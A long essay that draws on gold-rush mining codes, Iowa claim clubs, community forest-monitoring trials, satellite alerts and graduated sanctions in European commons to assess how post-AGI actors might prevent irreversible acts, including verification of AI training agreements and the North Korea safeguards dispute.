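Clay and Wright disagree with Umbeck about what the codes were for. Under the codes, jumping an abandoned claim was legal and was the most common way to get one, although legend treats claim jumpers as thieves. Most claims turned out to be poor. Miners dug just long enough to find that out, then went on looking for one of the few rich deposits, so each of them could expect to be a jumper about as often as a holder. They needed rules for how claims passed from one miner to another. Seven of the nine articles in the code for Poverty Hill and two neighbouring camps restricted claim holders by limiting the size or number of claims, prescribing how to mark them, or requiring the miner to be there working.

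Newcomers without claims could generally vote at the meetings, and they were unlikely to vote for rules that let the first arrivals keep everything. The Gold Mountain district let its miners leave claims idle through the winter of 1850, but under its revised code a year later, they could lose their claims if they failed to register in time. In an earlier paper, *Order Without Law?*, Clay and Wright argue that this system produced chronic insecurity and litigation.

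Umbeck, however, had evidence that miners considered their claims secure. They spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices that often paid nothing for months or years, and they bought the richer claims for thousands of dollars. When Congress offered full legal title in 1866, hardly anyone applied, and the gold yield barely changed. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the codes protected a miner's claim only while he kept working it.

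The miners' rules were harder to apply to larger projects. Kanazawa, in *Efficiency and/or Fairness?*, studied 64 codes and found that miners soon worked in teams, because bigger equipment paid better. Some companies dammed whole rivers to reach the gold in the bed, and a dam could flood another company's claims just upstream. In July 1851 miners at Mormon Island on the American River resolved that a company that flooded an existing claim had to pay damages. Kanazawa found little sign that rivals tore down each other's dams. McDowell adds, however, that river mining led to a great deal of litigation, and that river miners did not regulate themselves as holders of individual claims did. By then the state had courts, and an 1851 law required judges to admit the miners' customs as evidence. So the miners managed without a state for only two or three years, and they relied on the state most when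 a single project could do the most damage.

Californian mining codes also differed from the rules of an Alpine village such as Törbel, which restricted how many cows could graze and who could join. A mining district decided whose turn it was to dig, but did not limit the number of miners or the amount of gold they took. California's gold output peaked in 1852, four years after the discovery. Such rapid extraction was not a tragedy, since gold is useless in the ground. But the codes are evidence only that armed strangers can agree on how to divide a resource, not that they can agree to limit how much they take.

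### Claim clubs in Iowa

Prairie farmers lived on land that the government was about to sell. More than 10,000 people had settled in the Iowa country by 1836, when surveying began. *Squatter Constitutions* describes them as honest farmers who were legally trespassers. The first public auctions took place in 1838 at Dubuque and Burlington, where a stranger with cash could legally outbid a family for the farm it had cleared.

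The settlers responded by forming claim clubs. Each club kept a register of its members' claims and settled disputes among them before the sale. At the auction, one man bid the federal minimum of $1.25 an acre for each registered tract on behalf of its claimant. His neighbours crowded around him, and the threat of violence deterred outsiders from bidding more, which made the auction a formality.

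Historians used to regard this as frontier democracy at its best. Benjamin Shambaugh, who published the records of the Johnson County club, estimated that Iowa had had more than 100 clubs. In *The Iowa Claim Clubs* (1958), Allan Bogue could confirm only 26, and he argued that they did more for land speculation than for the protection of settlers. The count may be low partly because most clubs left almost no records. The argument about speculation is harder to dismiss, because a register that stops outsiders from bidding on a family's only farm works just as well for a man who holds several tracts to resell.

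In *The Political Economy of the American Frontier* (2013), the political scientist Ilia Murtazashvili treats the clubs, along with similar groups of miners, loggers and ranchers, as informal governments that supplied property rights before the state did and affected who later got legal title and at what price. On this view, a club could have served speculators and still given its members a workable system of property. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the people who paid for the system were the ones who benefited.

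The clubs also depended on the state they were defying. They could decide who bought the land, but only the federal government could give a title that the next buyer, or a bank, would accept. Post-AGI actors dividing up new territory would have no registry that could issue such titles.

### People outside the meeting

Both frontiers began on land where other people already lived. John Sutter, who owned the sawmill, promised Native people nearby $200 a year in goods if they respected his property. He and Marshall used this agreement to demand as much as half of the miners' gold. Traders weighed Native miners' gold with a special heavy ounce. Violence soon followed. According to McDowell, the same skill and confidence that let miners run a meeting also let them massacre Native people. By common estimates, California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in the late 1840s to about 30,000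 in the early 1870s, through killing, hunger, disease and forced labour. The state did little to help or hinder mining in its early years, but it reimbursed miners for the cost of fighting Native people.

Reports of peaceful camps therefore mostly describe how miners treated each other, and foreigners were only partly included. Eight of the 52 early codes restricted foreign miners, and Americans drove Spanish speakers from the diggings by force. In 1850 the legislature charged every foreign miner $20 a month. It repealed the fee a year later after merchants and newspaper editors protested, then brought it back at $3 in 1852. Foreign miners could not vote, but they were customers, which gave some voters a reason to defend them. Native Californians had much less of this protection.

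Mining also harmed farmers downstream. From the late 1850s, mining companies used powerful jets of water to wash away whole hillsides. The gravel and mud filled the riverbeds, and floods spread them over farms and towns in the Sacramento Valley. No miners' meeting had any reason to stop this, because miners profited from the gold while other people suffered the damage. The practice ended with *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Company* (1884), in which a federal court permanently forbade the company to dump its debris into the rivers.

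A defender of polycentric governance can fairly reply that the case shows the system working, since a court is one of its centres. But the system took about a quarter of a century to work, and it needed a body that could overrule the miners. If a few post-AGI actors made rules among themselves, most of humanity would be in the farmers' position, possibly without a court. Future generations would be even worse off, because they cannot sue or vote.

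### First claims in space

Nobody lives on the Moon or the asteroids, so a rush there would not begin by driving people out. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means, but it doesn't clearly settle whether a company that mines lunar ice owns the ice.

The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones, areas around an operation where others are expected to coordinate with the operator to avoid harmful interference. A zone is supposed to fit the size of the operation and end when the operation does, much like the mining camps' rule about tools in a hole. By the middle of 2025 more than fifty countries had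 signed, but China and Russia, two of the powers most able to contest a site, had not.

A first-claim rule can restrain people who have already arrived. Once a mining camp recognised claims, newcomers had to leave a working miner's ground alone, and safety zones might similarly keep two landers from wrecking each other's equipment. But the rule also rewards getting there first. Suppose five equally capable parties can race for a site worth $100 million to the winner. Each has a one-in-five chance, so each can justify spending up to $20 million, and together they may spend the full $100 million. Something like this happened in California, where at least 1.9 percent of all American-born men between 20 and 40 were living by the end of 1850, and where most miners lost money even at the height of the rush.

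Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) extends the race to the stars. In his model, colonists stop at places with usable resources and decide how long to stay, how many new ships to build, and how fast to send them. Most colonists might prefer to settle and conserve what they have. But those who settle fall behind, and the frontier fills with the descendants of those who moved on fastest, even if nobody wants the waste that results. The conclusion depends on nobody being able to hold back the leaders, and a first-claim rule would not hold them back, because it favours them.

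The miners' duty to work their claims would make matters worse. The duty made sense for gold because it stopped speculators from holding good ground without mining it. But the aim of a long reflection is to leave resources untouched, and an actor who would lose a star system by not using it has a strong reason to start using it. Either claims would have to remain valid without being worked, or nobody could be allowed to make them.

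Miners sometimes suspended the duty to work a claim for everyone. The Kelsey district's code of 1856 let them hold claims without working them from the start of July to the start of November, when water was short. An owner lost little by waiting during those months, because his rivals had no water either. Anyone walking past could also see whether somebody was digging on his claim. By contrast, actors who agreed to leave the stars alone would still be able to launch, and their rivals might not see the preparations in time.

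## Monitoring by users, satellites and automated systems

People can see each other's preparations most easily when they work side by side. A Valencian farmer waiting for water can check on his neighbour. In a large forest, somebody has to give up a day's work to find out whether strangers are felling trees at the far end. Post-AGI actors might make their preparations in a laboratory on another continent, where rivals would not see them in the course of their ordinary work.

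Satellites and automated sensors make it much cheaper to observe distant places, but observation is only the first of four steps, and all four must succeed for any of them to be useful. Someone has to detect an activity, identify who is doing it, report it to people who can act, and respond while a response still helps.

### Trials in six countries

Most field evidence on monitoring comes from communities that chose to monitor, and they may have been better organised to begin with. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They ran coordinated trials in six countries, randomly assigning 400 communities to receive a monitoring programme and 347 to go without one.

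| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with the programme | Communities without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
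| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

In all the trials summarised in Purohit's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, outside organisations trained local monitors and paid them to report on the resource for at least a year, and residents heard the findings through fliers or meetings. In five of the six countries, at least 80 percent of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter. Across all six, monitoring reduced use of the resource and left users more satisfied and better informed. The effects were modest, and largest where overuse had been worst.

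Because the communities were chosen at random, the trials avoid the doubt about cause and effect in the evidence on Indian forest guards. They show that monitoring itself helps and that outsiders can start it. But the trials lasted only about a year, and their modest effects fall far short of what is needed when the acts being monitored are irreversible.

Brazil was the exception on uptake. Many communities there failed at the first step, sensing, because groundwater is hard to see and measure, and the sensors did not work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were also less likely to monitor when their leaders or residents had trouble coordinating.

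The Ugandan trial had a more worrying result. Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, report that six paid monitors in each village walked set paths into the forest every month, then presented their findings at a village meeting. Overall forest use did not fall. Along the monitored paths, villages with monitors may have lost about 450 square metres less forest per village, although that result is fragile. In nearby areas that the monitors rarely or never visited, the same villages lost about 12,600 square metres more than the comparison villages. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that at least some people moved their cutting elsewhere because they feared punishment.

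In a University of Exeter (2021) news release, Eisenbarth suggested that monitoring might work better if it covered more ground or if villagers could not predict where the gaps were. Displacement is a serious risk for any agreement among post-AGI actors. An actor with sites in many countries, or eventually off Earth, could move its activity to far more places than a Ugandan household could, and monitoring 95 percent of those places may mostly shift the activity to the other 5 percent.

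### Satellite alerts in Peru

The Peruvian trial, described in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021), added satellites. Its 76 indigenous communities averaged 486 people and about 6,500 hectares each, and outsiders did most of the clearing, often with a resident's quiet help. Each community in the programme chose three monitors, who received monthly alerts showing where tree cover had disappeared and went to check those places using a smartphone mapping application. The monitors were paid for patrolling once a month, whatever they found. The community then decided whether to confront the intruders or call the authorities.

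In the first year, communities with the programme lost an average of 8.4 hectares less forest than the comparison communities, a reduction of about half. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 19.4 hectares less loss to 2.6 hectares more. In the second year the reduction was only 3.3 hectares, with an interval from 13.6 hectares less loss to 7.0 more. Neither result alone rules out zero effect, though pooling the results from all six countries did. The second-year figure may understate the benefit, because a government campaign against coca growing seems to have reduced clearing in the comparison communities.

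Monitors improved over the year, finding more clearings per kilometre without walking further. Before the programme, patrolling had suffered from free riding. Paying three people largely solved that, but it also turned a shared duty into the job of a few, and other residents became less willing to contribute to patrols. The arrangement is probably worthwhile as long as the funding continues. If an outside sponsor withdrew, the community might have neither paid monitors nor the old habit of patrolling together.

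Three of the 39 communities never started the programme. One was heavily involved in logging and didn't want it. The other two were so close to illegal activity that staff could not reach them safely. Monitoring was therefore missing in some of the places where offenders had the most to hide or the most power to keep people out. Great powers would probably go unmonitored for the same reasons.

### When an alert leads to a response

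Moffette, Alix-Garcia and Shea (2021), in *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics*, studied forest cells of one square kilometre in 22 tropical countries between 2011 and 2018, as free satellite alerts became available. Availability alone had no detectable effect on deforestation. In African areas that somebody had subscribed to watch, however, the chance of forest loss was 18 percent lower after the subscription than its average for 2011 to 2016, according to a summary by the University of Maryland. The researchers found no robust effect of subscriptions in Asia or South America.

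People who subscribe to alerts about a forest are probably planning to protect it anyway, so the African figure may partly reflect their other efforts. But making alerts available was not enough on its own, because in most places nobody on the ground was ready to use what the satellites detected.

In 2004 Brazil's space agency began running DETER, a system that compares satellite images of the Amazon to find recent clearings and sends their coordinates to Ibama, the federal environmental police. Ibama already had officers who could respond, but it had relied on its own intelligence and a telephone hotline, and they often arrived after the clearing was finished. By then the tractors had gone and it was difficult to find out who was responsible. Officers who arrive during clearing can seize or destroy the machinery, which hurts offenders far more than a fine.

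It is hard to measure how much satellite-guided enforcement reduces deforestation, because officers go where people are already clearing forest. A simple comparison could therefore make enforcement look like a cause of deforestation. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) addresses this problem by using differences in cloud cover. DETER cannot detect clearing through clouds, so in a cloudy year a municipality gets fewer alerts and fewer visits from Ibama, for reasons unrelated to how much its residents want to clear. The study followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016 and measured how enforcement affected forest loss the following year, controlling for rainfall and temperature. It estimated that increasing enforcement by half reduces deforestation by about 25 percent.

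Clouds could still affect clearing in ways the weather data miss, but the result is convincing because the mechanism is so simple. The result also concerns enforcement by a state, and *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement* credits the early success partly to coordination from the top of the Brazilian government, which provided money and political support. An earlier version of the DETER study, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), found no sign that clearing had moved to neighbouring areas, perhaps because the satellites covered the whole Amazon and not just a few paths into it.

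### Ships and methane

At sea, it is now much easier to detect vessels than to identify them. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to find vessels in satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 and matched them with the positions that ships broadcast by radio. About three quarters of the industrial fishing vessels detected were missing from public tracking. Many of them were probably not breaking the law, since countries differ on which ships must broadcast, and some governments track their fleets privately. But a satellite image doesn't show a vessel's name or owner, so a coastguard that wants to punish illegal fishing still has to send a boat.

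Methane leaks have the opposite problem. A large leak usually comes from a particular well or pipeline, so analysts can often identify the owner once a satellite has found the plume. The UN Environment Programme runs an alert system that notifies the government and company concerned. In 2024 it reported that about 1 percent of some 1,200 alerts had drawn a response, and in October 2025 it reported that the share had risen to 12 percent. Most alerts still went unanswered, although the leaks could often be fixed cheaply, because nobody could compel the recipients to respond.

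### Stopping an act in time

With leaks and clearings, a late response is still worth something, because it can prevent the next hectare of damage. A late response to an irreversible act is worth almost nothing. What matters is the lead time, the interval between the first detectable preparation and the moment when nobody can stop the act any more. The chance of stopping an attempt is then:

chance of stopping = chance of detecting it × chance that the response arrives within the lead time, given detection

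If monitors detect 90 percent of attempts and the response arrives in time for 80 percent of those, the response stops 72 percent of all attempts. Better sensors cannot raise this above 80 percent unless they also detect attempts earlier, which leaves more time for the response.

Delays in reporting also use up lead time. According to *Subscriptions to satellite alerts linked to decreased deforestation in Africa*, a Space Daily report, the tropical forest alerts could come as often as every eight days in clear weather, and subscribers got them in a weekly email. Even in clear weather, then, a user might not hear about a clearing until 15 days after it began. That is fast enough to save much of a forest, but an act with a lead time of ten days could be over before the email arrived.

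If the yearly chance of a completed act must stay below one in a million, and somebody attempts the act once a century on average, the system has to stop 99.99 percent of attempts. If it detected only 99 percent, one attempt in a hundred would get through even if every detected attempt were stopped instantly. The yearly chance of a completed act would then be one in 10,000, a hundred times too high.

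This assumes a fixed number of attempts, which is too pessimistic if actors give up when they expect to get caught. Deterrence could then greatly reduce the number of attempts, as it may have in Brazil. It would be less effective against an actor that is desperate, mistaken about its chances, or convinced that a rival is about to move first.

### False alarms

A system tuned to miss almost nothing will also raise many false alarms. Suppose an automated system screens 100,000 biology laboratories, one of which is preparing a pathogen for release. The system flags 99 percent of real cases (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of innocent laboratories (its false-positive rate). It will very likely flag the guilty laboratory, along with about 1,000 innocent ones, so any given alarm has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of being real.

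A village can tolerate false alarms because the worst outcome is usually an argument at the canal. Inspecting a thousand innocent laboratories is expensive but possible. But if the response to an alarm were a military strike, acting on every alarm would itself be catastrophic. If officials learned to ignore alarms because nearly all were false, they would probably ignore a real one too.

Several monitors can do much better than one, which is an argument for polycentric monitoring. Suppose five separate bodies, each as accurate as the system above, screen the same laboratories, and a response requires at least three of them to flag a laboratory. If their errors are independent, about one innocent laboratory in 100,000 gets three or more flags, which leaves about one false alarm for each true one. The chance of missing the guilty laboratory also falls to about one in 100,000, because at least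 three of the five would have to miss it.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the monitors are independent, which is often false. The same cloud can block the view of every satellite that takes ordinary photographs. Five bodies that use the same AI model to analyse their data could all make the same mistake, and an honest vaccine laboratory may look suspicious to all of them for the same reason. The monitors would need different methods as well as different owners, and they would have to agree within the lead time.

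### Verifying agreements on AI training

Large AI training runs are unusually easy to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a town. It is harder to find out what the chips are doing, since a computation that breaks an agreement looks much like a permitted one from outside, and no company or state wants to show a rival its code.

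Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed six largely independent layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two on separate devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A state that defeated one layer would still face the rest. They thought that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

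A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cap the size of training runs and restrict some AI research. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (introduced in 2022), which fit into two servers. Such a low limit makes sense if better methods keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs, but two servers are much harder to find than a data centre. Research would be harder still to monitor, because people can come up with better training methods without a dedicated facility.

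These proposals also apply to a world where AI developers depend on a few chip factories. After AGI, an actor might design and make its own chips, or might already have a trained system and not need another large training run. Verifiers would then have to check what the systems do, which they can't learn by counting chips.

### Who owns the monitors

Monitors in successful commons are usually users or answer to them, but satellites and chip sensors tend to belong to somebody else. The Peruvian programme dealt with this by letting communities choose the monitors and decide what to do with their findings, while the government's platform supplied the alerts and a non-governmental organisation paid for patrols. After a year, 91 percent of residents could name at least one monitor, and many had come to see the monitors as the people responsible for the forest.

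Local accountability doesn't always work best, however. In *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management*, Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues compared monitoring from below and from above in Ethiopian community forests and presented their results as support for government oversight. Where local leaders misuse a forest, residents may be too weak or too closely tied to them to object.

A single decision can switch off a central monitor. In the 2019 version of their paper, Assunção and colleagues noted that the federal government's proposed budget for 2020 would cut support for environmental monitoring and enforcement by up to half. A global monitor with a single owner would be more dangerous, because the owner could overlook its own preparations, invent evidence against a rival, or use what it learned about everyone's laboratories to get ahead. Separate owners who share their raw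 data can check each other. They can also sometimes detect an offence without the offender's cooperation, as when atmospheric stations helped trace banned CFC-11 emissions to eastern China.

Separate owners help little if the preparations give off no signal detectable from outside. DETER's original sensor recorded the forest in squares 250 metres wide, so it could miss small clearings. Someone could develop a pathogen in a room, and a plan to lock in values could exist only as files on a private computer. To detect these reliably, monitors would need to see inside laboratories, machines and perhaps homes, which is far more access than states give nuclear inspectors. A system built to block a short list of acts could end up able to control almost everything else, and whoever ran it would come close to being the central authority its builders had hoped to avoid.

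Monitoring the supplies an act requires would be less intrusive, much as counting cows in Törbel was easier than following each family. Companies that make synthetic DNA or advanced chips could record who buys what, and several independent bodies could inspect those records. This would also give earlier warning, since actors must buy materials before using them. It works only while there are few suppliers and actors cannot make the materials themselves, which advanced AI would probably make easier to do.

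## Graduated sanctions and the single irreversible violation

When monitors catch somebody breaking a rule, the group has to decide how hard to punish them. Long-lived commons often started with a very small penalty. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) reprints a 1621 rule from Exel, a Dutch common where some owners were keeping too many sheep. The commoners agreed to count every flock once a year. An owner over the limit paid 6 stuivers (small silver coins) for each extra sheep the first time and 12 the second time, and the rule left the amount for a third offence open.

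Graduated sanctions are penalties that start low and rise. De Moor and colleagues note that Ostrom valued them more for being forgiving at first than as punishment.

### What a mild first penalty does

A small fine allows for mistakes, since the owner may have miscounted the spring lambs or the official may have miscounted the flock. Six stuivers a head does an honest neighbour little harm, but a ruinous fine could turn a cooperative member against the whole arrangement. The offender also learns that the limit is enforced, that somebody counts the animals, and that the fine for the next offence will be double.

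A small fine also shows conditional cooperators that cheating gets noticed, which they need to know. A list of such fines helps the group correct its rules. If one owner is over the limit, that owner is probably at fault, but if half the village is, the limit may be wrong, and the commoners can change it at their next meeting.

Graduated sanctions depend on the commons surviving the offence. Exel could feed a few extra sheep for a summer and still have grass the following year. After the release of an engineered plague, forgiving an honest mistake doesn't bring back the dead, and a sanction teaches the offender the rule too late to prevent the deaths. Learning that somebody was monitoring no longer reassures the survivors, and there may be nobody left to fix any gap in the rule.

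### Whether commons need graduated sanctions

If successful commons always relied on mild first penalties, a world that could not afford them would be in serious trouble. But the historical evidence for them is weaker than Ostrom's list of principles suggests. De Moor and colleagues went through the rule books of 24 European commons, choosing ones that had lasted at least 180 years and had changed their rules several times:

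| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons studied | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules that carried a sanction | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Sanctions that varied with the circumstances or the offender's status | 1% | 27% | 0% |

More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no penalty, and hardly any penalties rose for repeat offences. De Moor and colleagues suggest that people who help to write their own rules understand the reasons for them and need less punishment. English commoners had less say, because the lord's manor court made the rules. This explanation is plausible, but the English rules survive in court records, and a court had more reason than a village meeting to write down a penalty.

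The results are weaker evidence against Ostrom than they first appear. Her principle, as worded in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, covers penalties that depend on the "seriousness and context of the offense". De Moor and colleagues counted some of these separately, such as penalties that differed between day and night. Many of the Spanish rules would qualify under the broader wording. The rule books also record only formal penalties, so they would not show graduated sanctions if an official let first offenders off with a scolding.

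De Moor and colleagues also conclude that commoners kept graduated sanctions mainly for immediate threats to the resource. Their main example is Coevorden, the Dutch common that used such sanctions most. Of its 99 graduated sanctions, 25 were for failing to brand horses, bury dead animals properly, or maintain fences and ditches. A quarter is a large share for three offences, but it hardly shows that graduated sanctions were used mainly for immediate threats.

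Dutch commoners were stricter about resources that do not grow back. The odds that a rule carried a sanction were about 2.4 times as high for peat and other materials from below the soil as for renewable resources. This pattern did not appear in England. De Moor and colleagues think vulnerable resources needed penalties with an immediate effect, which suggests that commoners themselves saw less room for leniency where a loss was permanent.

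### Experiments and models

*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants shared a resource and punished each other, either strictly or with penalties that started mild and grew with the offender's record. Graduated penalties were more effective in the long term. The results also partly supported letting participants choose the type of penalty rather than imposing one. The advantage of graduated penalties took time to appear, as one would expect, since an offender's record can matter only if the game continues after the first offence.

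*Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) studies a mathematical model with climate agreements in mind. Players form groups of four and start with 1 unit each. Each can contribute 0.1 to the common goal. If fewer than three contribute, a disaster occurs with some probability, and everyone in the group loses whatever they have left. Some contributors also pay a tax of 0.03 to support an institution that fines defectors 0.3.

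In a group that reaches its goal, an ordinary contributor ends up with 0.9 and one who also pays for enforcement ends up with 0.87. A defector would keep 1 without the fine but only 0.7 with it. Once the institution exists, defecting therefore leaves a player worse off than contributing, but each player would rather have somebody else pay for the institution, which is second-order free-riding again.

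Couto and colleagues then made the fine and the tax rise with the number of defectors in the group. When the risk of disaster was low, more than three times as many groups reached their goal as under a fixed fine and tax. Graduated fines alone produced more contributors but barely changed the number willing to pay for enforcement. Graduated taxes increased that number, because enforcers paid very little when there was nobody to punish.

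That idea is useful for any group that has to fund its own enforcement. But the model graduates sanctions by how many people are cheating, not by an offender's record, so the results don't show that a lenient first penalty works. The improvement was also greatest when disaster was unlikely. A group could succeed even if one in four members defected, and players could still learn by copying whoever had done better after some groups had lost everything. When a violation is irreversible, one defector is enough to cause the disaster, and there are no later rounds in which to learn from it.

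*Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) simulates players whose penalties depend on how little they contribute. Graduated penalties produced more cooperation when players were matched at random, while strict penalties produced more when players always faced the same neighbours. A handful of great powers facing the same rivals for decades looks more like the second case. However, punishers in the simulation could benefit by taking over the place of a neighbour they had ruined, which would be undesirable in a peaceful order.

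Groups may not need graduated penalties. In a working paper by Zosh and colleagues, simulated users who elected representatives to set policy managed a commons fairly well without adopting such penalties. Punishment of any kind may also be insufficient. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) found that, in a model of a renewable resource, carefully adjusted punishment was not enough unless cooperators also paid attention to how fast the resource could regrow.

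These results suggest that graduated sanctions help when people meet repeatedly, but that some groups do well without them. This is mildly encouraging for a world that has to prevent irreversible acts, because its institutions might survive without lenient penalties. But the groups that did without them shared commons that could tolerate some cheating.

### The survival sum

A short calculation shows how little cheating a world with irreversible acts could tolerate. Suppose that *n* actors are each able to commit such an act, that each has a probability *p* of doing so in any given year, and that the order has to last *T* years. The chance that nobody ever commits the act is:

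(1 − p)^(nT)

The exponent is *nT* because every actor has to hold back in every year. With fifty actors, a yearly violation probability of 0.1 percent each, and a period of 100 years, the exponent is 5,000 and the probability of avoiding any violation is about 0.7 percent. A single actor would have a 90 percent chance of committing no violation in that period. For the whole group to have a 90 percent chance, each actor's yearly probability has to fall to about 1 in 47,000.

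Only the first violation matters here. A penalty that kept every offender from offending again would be a great success in Exel, but it would leave the 0.7 percent unchanged. Sanctions can improve that figure only by deterring or stopping first offences, and a mild first penalty deters them less than a harsh one.

The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, which they would not. At the opposite extreme, only one kind of event, such as a world war, could drive any of the fifty to commit the act, and it would drive all of them to it in the same year. Each actor's yearly probability would still be 0.1 percent, but the chance of a century without a violation would rise to about 90 percent. The true chance probably lies between the two figures.

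If each actor's probability of a violation really is low, dependence between actors cannot add much risk. The chance of at least one violation is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, *nTp*. At 1 in 50,000 per actor per year, that sum is 10 percent, so the group would have at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding any violation, however closely its members' decisions were linked.

It would be hard to get the probability that low and keep it there. One actor's preparations may frighten its rivals into preparing as well, which raises the probability for all of them. Well-meaning actors also pose a risk. If several of them can each take a step alone, the one that most overestimates the step's benefits is likely to take it, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

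The average can also hide a single dangerous actor. If 49 actors posed no risk and the fiftieth had a 2 percent chance of committing the act each year, the chance of getting through a century without it would be 13 percent. Mild penalties that keep most members friendly would do little to stop the fiftieth.

### When nobody is left to punish

Perhaps penalties could make up for this by being enormous. An actor that cares only about its own gain will hold back if:

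chance of detection × chance that punishment follows × size of the penalty > gain from the act

In a village, officials can almost always punish a thief they detect, because both are still there after the theft. Suppose a violation brings a gain of 10, the penalty is 100 and the chance of detection is 90 percent. The expected penalty is then 90, which exceeds the gain. If the violation also has a 90 percent chance of destroying the punishers or putting the offender beyond their reach, the expected penalty falls to 9, which is less than the gain. A harsher penalty could raise the expected penalty above the gain again, but not if the chance of punishment is zero.

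Some irreversible acts could reduce the chance of punishment to almost zero. An engineered plague might kill the people who would have punished its makers. A group that locked its values into the AI systems running the world would control the courts. The owners of a self-replicating probe are easier to punish if they stay on Earth, but some might travel with it, and punishing the owners doesn't bring back the probe.

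Nuclear powers tried to solve this problem by putting missiles on submarines, so that a victim could still retaliate after losing its cities. This may well have prevented wars. But the threat deters only leaders who believe it and want to survive. It does not prevent accidents, and carrying it out would add a second catastrophe to the first.

### Punishing the preparations

The best reply is to make preparing for the irreversible act the offence. Most such acts require preparation, and most preparations are reversible. For example, inspectors can close an unlicensed laboratory and destroy a stock of dangerous material. With this change, graduated sanctions regain nearly all the advantages they lost. Officials can forgive an honest mistake in a declaration, an offender can learn from a warning, rivals can see that inspectors notice evasions, and everyone can fix a bad rule before it leads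 to irreversible harm.

Commoners in Coevorden already did something like this. Owners had to brand their animals before letting them onto the common. Anyone who didn't paid 1 daalder, a large silver coin, and had eight days to brand them. Missing that deadline cost another daalder. After a third warning, officials confiscated the unbranded animals. Failing to brand a horse did no harm to the common, but officials couldn't enforce any limit on an owner's animals without being able to identify them. The rule therefore punished a step that came before the damage, and its final penalty removed the animals that could cause it.

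For irreversible acts, the last penalty would have to remove the actor's ability to commit them. A larger fine would not deter an actor that expects to be out of reach next week, but confiscating its equipment works whatever the actor expects.

The whole sequence of sanctions must also fit within the lead time, with enough time left for the final intervention. Three warnings, each followed by a two-month wait, take half a year, which is too long if the offender needs only four months to commit the violation.

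If it all worked, the survival calculation would be much less daunting. Suppose each of the fifty actors still had a 0.1 percent chance of starting preparations in a given year. To reduce each actor's annual chance of completing the act to 1 in 47,000, the system would have to stop about 98 percent of attempts. That is demanding, but inspectors could measure their performance against it by studying the attempts they caught.

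### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

Nuclear safeguards are the closest thing to a real test. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. The penalties are roughly graduated. Inspectors ask questions, then request wider access. The agency's board can declare a breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which, as RFE/RL explains, can impose sanctions or authorise force.

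North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992. It declared its nuclear material on 4 May, and inspections began the same month. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors soon found that the declared plutonium and waste did not match their own analysis, and the mismatch suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted. They asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, one of them recently covered and landscaped.

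The IAEA started gently. By its director general's account of talks in Vienna at the end of November 1992, he asked only to visit the sites and take samples, relying on an earlier invitation from North Korea's minister. The director general did not yet demand a special inspection, the formal procedure for suspicious cases. The minister replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal".

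Each side then responded to the other with a stronger step. A UN account of the dispute gives the sequence. On 25 February 1993 the agency's board endorsed a demand for a special inspection and set a deadline. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The board found it in breach on 1 April, and on 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" it to comply. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it and accept normal inspections at its seven declared sites, but the two suspicious sites remained closed to inspectors.

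In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded the spent fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors take the samples they needed, which destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had already made. The IAEA cut off most technical aid, and North Korea left the agency. American officials considered bombing the reactor site but feared a war that could devastate South Korea. Under a deal made that October, North Korea froze its reactor and its plant for extracting plutonium, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors.

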